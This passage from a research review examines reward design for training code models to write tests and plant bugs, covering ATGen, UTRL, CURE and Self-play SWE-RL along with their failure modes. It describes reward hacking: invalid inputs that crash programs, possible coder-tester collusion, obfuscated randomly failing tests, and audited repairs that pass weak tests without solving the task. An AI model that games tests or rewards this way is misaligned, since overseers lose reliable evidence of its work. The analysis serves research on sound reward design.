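- A sound test that killed new mutants earned a reward for them, with more for mutants in complicated code, plus a bonus for making specific checks.

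The researchers capped the bonus so that the model could not raise it by piling checks into one test.

On a set of short Python problems, the trained model killed 74.03% of the mutants with an average of 6.14 tests. When the researchers rewarded all kills, including repeats, the score fell to 65.1%. When they instead removed the growing penalty, which had discouraged redundant tests, the score stayed high but the average set grew to 14.20 tests.

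Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, had the model write the whole set at once. Their basic reward was

0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference solution + 0.8 × mutation score

They gave no reward for coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run, because a test can run most of a program yet accept almost any wrong answer if it checks only that the program returns something. A model trained with the basic reward alone still wrote larger sets than the untrained model, 3.43 tests against 2.53. So they added a bonus for sets that no other set in the group beat on both quality and size, and credited each test with the mutants it was the first to kill.

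In the worked example, three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants. Their credits are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, which average 0.14. Subtracting the average gives +0.26, −0.12 and −0.14. The second test caught two mutants that the first had missed, yet it is penalized almost as much as the third, which added no new kills. If those two mutants resembled a rare but serious bug, training would discourage the kind of test that finds it, although the two kills would still slightly raise the reward for the set as a whole.

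Their trained model killed 49.9% of the mutants in a collection of Python library functions, using 2.60 tests on average, while their reimplementation of MIST-RL killed 31.3% using 4.67. The model also did better against real incorrect contest submissions, at 44.6% compared with 32.4%. But its smaller test sets were less reliable. On the library functions, 68.8% of its tests passed on the correct program, compared with 72.7% for MIST-RL.

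A high mutation score is useful only if the mutants resemble real bugs. According to *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), mutants made by fixed rules often don't capture the variety of real faults. Language models may make better ones, since *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites evidence that mutants made by language models often fail the same tests as real vulnerabilities.

### ATGen and its reward terms

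ATGen, the system built by Li and colleagues, receives a problem and one faulty program. Its reward has three parts with equal weights:

*R* = *w*₁ × accuracy + *w*₂ × attack + *w*₃ × format

The accuracy term rewards an expected output that matches the reference solution's output. The attack term adds reward if the faulty program crashes or gives a different output, but only when the expected output is right. The format term rewards putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.

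The researchers took 3,000 problems from two collections of programming exercises and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, attempt them. Its faulty attempts provided 16,822 pairs of a problem and a program for training, and 911 for testing. All the models in this table have seven billion parameters except GPT-4-turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published:

| Model | Correct expected output | Sound test that exposes the program |
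|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 26.56% | 14.37% |
| UTGen, trained on fixed examples | 31.83% | 16.24% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.16% | 23.38% |
| ATGen, fixed faulty programs | 71.56% | 34.02% |
| ATGen, with harder programs added | 74.42% | 36.99% |

For the last row, the researchers replaced a faulty program whenever the current model could already expose it. They sampled new attempts from GPT-4o-mini until they found one that was wrong but passed the model's test, or gave up. Asking GPT-4o-mini to hide a bug would have taken less compute, but they worried that deliberate bugs would differ from natural ones. Most of the improvement had already come from the reward, and the harder programs raised the success rate by about three more percentage points, or 27 of the 911 test pairs.

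Li and colleagues also changed the reward, using the version with fixed faulty programs. To see how good the inputs were, they replaced the model's expected output with the correct one and ran the test again:

| Reward | Correct expected output | Sound test that exposes the program | Input exposes it with the correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 65.64% | 30.29% | 47.09% |
| Attack term alone | 67.72% | 29.74% | 47.53% |
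| Accuracy, plus pay for the input alone | 44.67% | 30.07% | 62.56% |

Using the attack term alone made little difference, probably because it already contains the soundness check. Rewarding inputs separately produced better inputs, but the model then often got the expected output wrong. Inputs that expose bugs tend to be unusual cases whose correct outputs are harder to work out. The share of usable tests stayed at about 30% under all three rewards.

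### Soundness first, then counterexamples

Instead of adding the two goals together, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained on one after the other. With *W*(*x*) as the output of a wrong program, their rewards are

- Stage 1: 1 if *R*(*x*) = *y* and the test is not an example from the problem statement; otherwise 0.
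- Stage 2: 1 if the test also satisfies *W*(*x*) ≠ *y*; otherwise 0.

The rule about examples keeps the model from earning the stage 1 reward by copying a test it has just read. It blocks only exact copies, so an example with one number changed would still count if its answer were right. Stage 1 therefore allows easy tests, so stage 2 has to make them useful.

The researchers started with 25,433 problems from TACO, a public collection, and kept 6,318 that had at least 50 tests and a solution that passed them all. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters to write both programs and tests, and moved to stage 2 when about 75% of the tests were sound.

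For the smaller model, starting with stage 2 gave almost no reward for a long time, because a test had to be sound and also expose a failure. If only 1% of tests succeed, a group of 16 contains a success about 15% of the time. In the other groups, every test earns 0, so training has no basis for favoring one test over another.

Xu and colleagues judged the tests by how well they picked out correct programs. For each TACO problem, the larger model wrote 16 programs and one test for each, then chose the program that passed the most tests. Before training, choosing this way raised the share of correct answers from 14.36% for a single attempt to 18.67%. After training, it raised the share from 24.09% to 35.35%.

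The effect of stage 2 is easier to see when one of the problem's own tests is also available. After stage 1 alone, adding the model's tests to that one raised the share of correct answers from 35.83% to 36.70%. After both stages, adding them raised it from 36.26% to 39.40%. The two versions of the model wrote almost equally good programs on a first attempt, so the difference probably comes from the tests.

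The model writes only one test per request, which the researchers consider inefficient. They hesitated to reward whole sets of tests because the obvious rewards can be gamed. Rewarding the number of correct tests would favour writing many easy ones, and rewarding the share that are correct would favour writing a few safe ones.

### What crashes and timeouts invite

In stage 2, a test also succeeds if the wrong program crashes or runs out of time, as long as the reference solution gives the expected output. Xu and colleagues chose this to encourage tests that reveal endless loops and unhandled errors, which are real bugs. But the reward doesn't check whether the problem allows the test's input.

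Suppose the problem statement guarantees that the list contains at least one number. The model submits an empty list as a test and gives 0 as the expected output, which the reference solution happens to print. A buggy program that ignores the last number crashes on this test because it tries to start from the first number. The test earns the full reward without exposing the program's real bug. If someone later uses the test to choose between programs, it will also reject correct programs that rely on the guarantee.

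The model can exploit timeouts in a similar way. An input far beyond the stated limits can make a slow but acceptable program run too long. The model has to write out the input and its answer, which rules out enormous lists, but a single large number can make some programs run for hours.

The stage 2 reward can't detect either problem because it runs the test only on the reference and on a program already known to be wrong. Xu and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that every input is valid, but they don't report how often this was true. Researchers could reject inputs that break the stated limits before running any program, much as Topcoder's rules excluded some kinds of reports. They could also run each test on several correct programs and discard it if any of them fails. Luo and colleagues' benchmark keeps eight correct submissions for each problem, which would allow this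 check.

### Without a reference solution

Outside training exercises, there is often no correct program to compare with. One substitute is to run many programs on the same input and treat the most common output as correct. This works if correct programs agree and incorrect ones make different mistakes, but it fails when many programs make the same mistake.

For the list −3, −2, −1, five of the ten programs print 0, three print the correct −1, and two print −2. A reward based on agreement with the most common answer would favor a test that expects 0, which fails all three correct programs, and reject the correct test that expects −1. Luo and colleagues found that repeated mistakes of this kind are common in contest submissions.

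A related method chooses the program that passes the most generated tests, as Xu and colleagues did. They proved when this can be trusted. Let α be the chance that a test has a wrong expected output, and δ the chance that a test is sound and exposes a given wrong program, taking the program that is hardest to expose. With *N* programs and *K* independent tests, and at least one correct program among them, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

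(*N* − 1) × e^(−*K*(δ − α)² ÷ 2)

provided that δ is greater than α. With 16 programs, 64 tests and a gap of 0.5 between δ and α, the chance is at most about 0.5%. With a gap of 0.2, the formula gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing. More false tests narrow the gap, and writing more tests of the same quality doesn't help once α exceeds δ. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model shows how little poor tests can contribute. Choosing among 16 programs with its own tests raised its score on TACO only from 5.63% to 5.78%.

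Another substitute is a learned reward model, which predicts from the text of a test whether it would be useful. For *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) collected 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go and trained such a model on all but 1,192, which they kept for validation. It predicts whether a new test runs correctly, covers more lines and kills more mutants. Its average F1 score across the three predictions was 0.69. The largest version they tried evaluated all the samples in under three hours, while building and running everything took several days.

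They then compared the predicted share of useful tests with the share found by running them, for tests written by several language models:

| Tests written by | Language | Useful when run | Useful according to RM-RF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Go | 67% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | Java | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Python | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | All three | 36% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | All three | 8% | 27% |

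The overall figures for GPT-5 are close only because the errors in different languages cancel out. In Java, RM-RF predicted that 27% of the tests were useful when 7% were, so at least 20 of every 27 tests it approved were useless. If researchers used these predictions as a reward, training would favour whatever led RM-RF to approve useless tests. Bruches and colleagues had not tried this. They also count a sound test as useful if all it does is cover more lines, so a test that checks almost nothing can qualify.

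The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward for test generation mainly on execution results and refining it with learned judgments. Running even a small random sample of the approved tests would show whether the learned judgments were drifting from the actual results.

### OpenAI's critic models

Before most of this work, OpenAI trained models to describe bugs in prose. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a critic, CriticGPT, using a reward model that predicted those rankings. Because the bugs were planted, the contractors had something definite to look for, but they tended to rate their own descriptions more highly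 than independent raters did.

Longer critiques caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance when choosing between critiques, using

score = predicted rating + *m* × number of passages marked as faulty

Suppose one critique has a predicted rating of 2.0 and marks three passages, and another has a rating of 1.5 and marks six. With *m* = 0.1, the scores are 2.3 and 2.1, so the first critique wins. With *m* = 0.3, they are 2.9 and 3.3, so the second wins. The second term adds a small bonus for each reported bug, so the predicted rating has to be what discourages bogus reports.

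CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review the code. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. Later projects, including ATGen, express the claimed bug as a test that a computer can check, so the reward no longer depends on a person's opinion. That works only for bugs that show up when a program runs. Some of CriticGPT's comments were about security weaknesses or unclear code, which a single input and output may not be enough to demonstrate.

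### Where the comparison with human testers breaks down

A tester who files a bogus report usually knows it and may worry about being caught. A model can write a false test by accident, and if the reward is high, training makes similar tests more common without anyone deciding to cheat. Fear of dismissal, concern for reputation and conscience restrain some employees, but the reward calculation has no obvious equivalent, so researchers have to fix the calculation itself.

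They can do this because they already have a program known to be correct. Most employers don't, since a company with a correct version of its product would sell it. Managers therefore have to rely on people to decide whether each report is valid, and the bonus may affect those people too.

The reference solution ends arguments over whether behaviour is "by design". Finding errors in the specification is also a useful part of testing, however, and the model gets no reward for it. In Bolton's example, a program rejects a reasonable number as too big. A reference solution written to the same specification would reject it too, so a test that expects the program to accept the number earns 0.

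A test-writing model has no colleagues to coach, so it resembles the outside bug hunters more than staff. Some qualities of a test still go unrewarded, such as whether a developer can read it and understand the failure. Huang and colleagues use the number of tests as a rough measure of the effort needed to maintain them, but two short, clear tests may take less effort to maintain than one obscure test.

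Researchers can also train two copies of a model, remove one term from the reward for one of them, and give both the same problems. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of a penalty for redundant tests this way. Employers such as Kaner could not run this experiment on people, because they could not hire the same testers twice and pay them differently.

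## Training a test-writing model together with a code-writing model

So far, the programs that a test-writing model had to expose came from a fixed collection or, in the ATGen system of Li and colleagues, from another model that supplied harder programs without learning anything itself. Researchers can also train the code-writing model at the same time, so that each model's work helps to set the other's reward. As in a company, it then matters who gains when a program has one more bug:

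| Reward scheme | Tester or bug writer | Coder | The pair | What it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed: a program fails a test | +1 | −1 | 0 | False tests |
| Shared: a program passes a test | +1 | +1 | +2 | Tests that any program passes |
| Shared: one writes a bug, the other repairs it | +1 | +1 | +2 | Easy bugs written on purpose |

Models have no money to divide, so the pair's total matters less than it did for Damon and his tester. Training adjusts each output according to its own reward. If the models' rewards are opposed, the coder has nothing to offer the tester in exchange for silence. When they share a reward and a test that every program passes earns 1, training makes such tests more common without any communication between the models.

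### UTRL: two models with opposed rewards

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, against each other. In their method, UTRL, both models read only the problem statement. The tester writes a set of tests and the coder writes a program. Each problem comes with a reference solution, and the researchers ignore any test that the reference fails when they look for faulty programs. The rewards are then

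- tester = λ × (programs that fail at least one valid test ÷ all programs) + (1 − λ) × (valid tests ÷ the larger of τ and the number of tests)
- coder = valid tests passed ÷ valid tests

In the paper's example, the tester writes five tests, and three are valid. Four of six programs fail at least one of the valid tests, so the first fraction is 4/6, or about 0.67. The number τ discourages the tester from writing very few tests. If τ is 5, a tester that writes one safe test gets 0.2 for validity instead of 1.

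These rewards are opposed, but they don't sum to zero. If a program passes nine of ten valid tests, the coder earns 0.9 and the tester still gets full credit for a catch. When λ is above 0.1, the two models' combined reward is higher for this program than for a perfect one. But neither model can gain from this, because Lee and colleagues train one while the other stays fixed, and the coder receives no part of the tester's reward.

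Lee and colleagues trained on 15,249 problems from the TACO collection. In the first round, the share of programs that the tester caught levelled off at 0.626. It fell to 0.375 after they trained the coder against those tests, and a second round of training the tester raised it to 0.447. A third round brought no notable improvement. They believe that a larger tester would keep improving for longer.

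To judge the tests, they had a separate model write 32 programs for each problem and chose the one that passed the most tests:

| Tests written by | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on examples of good tests | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with UTRL | 14.9% |
| The collection's own tests | 20.3% |

The coder learned almost as much from the tester as a copy did when rewarded on the collection's own tests. It solved 15.3% of 945 problems at the first attempt, about six fewer than the copy, which solved 15.9%. Another copy, rewarded on tests written by GPT-4o, stayed below 12%.

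### CURE: one model in both roles

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method in which a single model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. The model is given no reference solution, but each problem comes with trusted tests, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them. As the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out, training without reference code can therefore still involve reference supervision.

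The coder's reward is the number of trusted tests that its program passes, so it neither gains nor loses from the tests that the model itself writes. The reward for a generated test depends on the correct programs:

- If they all pass, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail.
- If any of them fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass.

Here is how the rule would score four tests on the ten programs from the earlier example, which look for the largest number in a list:

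| List | Expected output | Correct programs | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, −2 | −1 (right) | Pass | 2 of 7 | +5 |
| 5, 2, 1 | 5 (right) | Pass | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| −3, −1, −2 | 7 (false) | Fail | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| −3, −1, −2 | 0 (false) | Fail | 5 of 7 | −5 |

An incorrect test that expects 7 earns as much as a correct but useless one. This makes sense if the tests are used only to choose between programs, because a test that every program fails doesn't change their ranking. It would make less sense in a company, where a false bug report wastes somebody's time.

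The correct programs are also the only way to detect a false test. If all 16 programs for a problem are wrong, a test that every program fails gets the highest reward in its group, even if the test is false. Researchers would have to leave such problems out of the tester's training.

Wang and colleagues derived this reward from the quantity

μ = *p*ᵤ (1 − *p*₀₁) − (1 − *p*ᵤ) *p*₀₀

where *p*ᵤ is the share of tests that are correct, *p*₀₁ is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *p*₀₀ is the chance that it passes a false one. As with the earlier bound on choosing a program by its tests, writing more tests helps only if μ is positive.

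They warned that a simpler reward, given for any test that all correct programs pass, would lead to trivial tests. When they tried it, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of false ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward. If 80% of tests are correct in both cases, μ is 0.43 with the simple reward and 0.49 with the full one. Testers under a quota file trivial bugs for a similar reason, since both rules reward any valid report or test, useful or not.

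After training on 4,500 problems, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved on five collections of problems. On average, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points, the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 5.3 points, and the share solved by choosing among 16 programs by 9.0 points.

### Self-play SWE-RL: writing bugs in order to repair them

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained one 32-billion-parameter model to plant bugs in real software projects and then repair them. The planted bugs were an intended part of the training, unlike those that cost Damon's employer money.

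The model first finds out how to run a project's tests. It then adds a bug to the code and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. A program checks that the original code passed the tests, that enough of them now fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. A repair is successful if it passes the tests that the original code passed.

In its second role, the model sees the damaged project and the tests that the bug writer removed. Before judging a repair, the researchers restore the original test files so that the model can't succeed by editing them. They also delete the project's history, because the model could copy the old code from it.

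The model makes about eight attempts at each bug. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the rewards are

- bug writer = −1 if the bug fails the checks; −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1; otherwise 1 − 1.8*s*
- repairer = +1 for each attempt that passes all the tests, and −1 for each that doesn't

| Successful attempts out of 8 | Bug writer | Repairer, average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | −1.80 |
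| 1 | 0.78 | −0.75 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 8 | −0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Except for bugs that no attempt repairs, the two roles' rewards add up to only 0.2*s*. The game is therefore close to zero-sum, like Chen's scheme of paying his testers from his own pocket, and the two roles together gain almost nothing extra from an easy bug. By these formulas, the bug writer does best with bugs that a repair attempt has about a 26% chance of fixing, while the researchers' own estimate is around 20%.

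Wei and colleagues tested the model on two benchmarks of real software problems. Its success rate rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The measurement error on SWE-bench Verified is typically about 2 points. A version trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than the one trained on new bugs.

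### Easy bugs when both sides gain

One experiment by Wei and colleagues nearly recreated the bonus at Damon's company. The bug writer earned +1 for any bug that passed the checks, however easy it was to repair. The repairer earned +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, so their combined reward averaged 2*s*, where *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed. It was therefore highest when every repair succeeded.

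The original reward had only a slight, largely negligible advantage, although the workplace cases would lead us to expect many easy bugs and little learning. The researchers suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the bug writer much. The instructions may also have helped, because they told the model to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes, and set a minimum number of files to change. The experiment measured how well the model learned to repair code, so it doesn't show whether the bugs became easier.

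When Wei and colleagues asked the model to introduce bugs without detailed guidance, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and learned least from them. These changes resemble Damon's "Or" in place of "And", but they don't show that the model was exploiting a reward, since a small change is also the most obvious way to carry out a vague instruction.

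Wei and colleagues also worked out how a much more capable bug writer could win. It could write a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time, whatever the repairer does. If the researchers required repeatable results, it could calculate the "random" number from the text of the code and make an exception for the original version. If they kept the tests fixed, it could put the random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so that nobody could find it. The repairer's best response would then be to do nothing. It would be very hard to show that a test like this is invalid.

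A bug writer could also keep to one narrow kind of task and adjust the difficulty by chaining tasks together. If the repairer solves a single task 70% of the time, it solves a chain of four about 24% of the time, which is close to the best rate for the bug writer. The repairer would then practise very little else, much as a tester paid by the bug stays too long in a buggy area. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical and doubt that a model unaware of its own training would find them.

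### What the experiments observed

| Prediction from the workplace | UTRL | CURE | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs written on purpose | No reward for them | No reward for them | Trivial bugs after a vague instruction |
| Tests that the coder can always pass | A small reward for validity | More of them under the simpler reward | Blocked, since some tests must fail |
| False tests that are hard to refute | Possible where the reference is wrong or too narrow | Possible where no program is correct | Described in theory |

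None of the main experiments in the three papers measured collusion between coder and tester. They measured the quality of the programs, tests and repairs, which can improve even while a minority of rewards go to useless work. To detect collusion, researchers could compare how often the coder passes the tester's tests with how often it passes tests that neither model influences. If the first rate rose while the second stayed flat, the models would be learning to agree with each other rather than to write correct code.

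Later work has kept some outside check on the models. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, published in October 2026, discusses UTRL and ATGen together with Sol-Ver, in which a model learns by both solving and verifying coding tasks, and TCS, which trains in two stages like the method of Xu and colleagues. Other projects from 2026 set models against each other to repair the tests themselves. In one, cited in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, repeated attacks and repairs cut an attacking model's success rate on a benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%.

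### How often tests accept wrong programs

A code-writing model gains from a weak test even if nobody weakened it deliberately. For the audit, Shreshth Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked models to write repairs that pass the tests without solving the problem. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a repair that behaved differently from the reference repair when run. One such repair returned the same text for every input of a certain type, because the test expected that text.

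| Attacking model | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing part of the reference repair | 32.0% |

A different repair may still be acceptable. For Sonnet 5.5 in the second row, in only 21.8% of tasks the difference appeared on an input that the problem description mentions. But the first two rows show that the same tests become weaker as the model facing them improves. This matters for training, because a coder trained against a fixed set of tests also improves.

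These were deliberate attacks, so Rajan also examined repairs that had been used to train a coding model. The model's developers had kept each repair because it passed its tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Of 873 repairs whose text differed from the reference, 19.4% gave a different result on a case mentioned in the problem description. A reviewing model classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong and the remaining differences as harmless or unclear. The rates in two other training collections were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts, and another reviewing model would have classified about 10% as wrong instead of 6.9%.

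A small calculation shows what this does to a coder. Suppose it makes four attempts at a problem, of which one is right, one is wrong but passes the tests, and two fail:

| Attempt | Reward with weak tests | Compared with the average | Reward with sound, thorough tests | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Wrong but passes weak tests | 1 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
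| Two that fail | 0 | −0.50 each | 0 | −0.25 each |

When the tests are too weak to distinguish a wrong program from a right one, training encourages both equally. If the wrong program is also easier to write, the code-writing model will produce it more often, and its share of the reward will grow.

Evidence is mixed on how much training with leaky tests harms a finished model. Rajan makes no claim about training, but cites a small experiment in which models trained with leaky and sound tests differed by only 0.20 points on unseen problems. Another project he cites strengthened the tests in three training collections and reported gains. He also cites research in which models that learned to exploit coding rewards went on to misbehave in other ways, so the damage may not show up in a coding score.

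### Remedies and their costs

All three training methods have a fixed outside check. This is the best-supported remedy because an automatic run decides each case, and neither model can change the result by argument. The comparisons are also cheap to run, and the audit spent about $46 on model calls to examine 876 repairs.

Building a good check takes more work. SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours, about 50 minutes per task, repairing or retiring 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Even after that, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks with an incorrect fix.

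A language model is a cheaper but less reliable check. Rajan had one judge whether new tests would block wrong repairs, and it was right in 31 of the 61 cases that running the tests could settle. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 coding transcripts, which a model wrote and software engineers checked. About half contained a trick to earn undeserved reward. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection F1 score of 63% when it compared several transcripts and 45% when it saw one at a time. Newer models may do better, but as with RM-RF, training would reward whatever the judge misses.

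**Separate models.** With separate models, training one cannot accidentally affect the other, and researchers can freeze one while the other trains. But they have to train both, and they lose the benefit a single model can get from practising both skills. There is little direct evidence that separation prevents gaming. Lee and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with their own method and compared it with the same model trained with CURE. When using its tests to choose among 32 programs, their model solved 14.1% of problems, and the CURE model solved 9.7%. The gap can't be credited to separation, because the two methods also differ in their rewards and in whether the model writes one test or a set.

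Researchers can also train a tester first and then freeze it. Wang and colleagues used a finished tester as the only source of reward for a new coder. Over 150 training steps, the coder improved about as much as one rewarded by trusted tests. Because the tester was frozen, it could not drift towards agreement with the coder, but longer training would give the coder more time to find errors that the tester misses.

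**Rewards that sum to zero** remove the joint gain from an easy bug without extra computation. The evidence that they improve learning is weak, since Wei and colleagues got almost the same results when they rewarded every valid bug. They also don't help with the randomly failing test, which benefits the bug writer and hurts the repairer. For that problem, Wei and colleagues recommend basing bugs on a wide range of real projects and stopping self-play before the bug writer finds its best strategy, but this gives up some of the unlimited practice that makes self-play attractive.

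Held-out tests, which neither model sees, can reveal a coder that has learned only to pass its partner's tests. They have to be good tests, and they have to be kept out of training. If researchers repeatedly choose between training runs by their held-out scores, they start to favour programs that exploit flaws in the held-out tests.

### Where opposed rewards bring back old disputes

Giving the tester and the coder opposing rewards works best when a program's output is clearly right or wrong, because the tester can then earn more only by finding real failures and the coder only by removing them. When the specification is unclear, these rewards recreate the dispute between human testers and developers over whether a behavior is a bug or "by design", in which each side has something to lose by conceding.

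The audit found examples of this in the training data. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained model's repair followed the written problem description more closely than the reference repair did. A check against the reference would have marked the coder wrong for doing what it was asked. OpenAI also found this fault when it audited 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, at least 59.4% of which had tests that rejected correct solutions. A coder in training can't dispute such a result the way a developer can with a tester.

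A tester in training can even learn to seek out such cases. In the earlier problem of finding any two numbers that add up to ten, suppose the list is 3, 7, 4, 6. The reference solution prints 3 and 7, and the coder's program prints 4 and 6. UTRL's rule would treat a test that expects 3 and 7 as valid, reward the tester as if it had caught a bug, and penalize the coder. The tester would get no reward for testing a correct program on a list with only one answer, so training would favour lists with several. Researchers can prevent this by replacing the fixed expected output with a small program that accepts any correct pair, but somebody has to write one for each problem of this kind.
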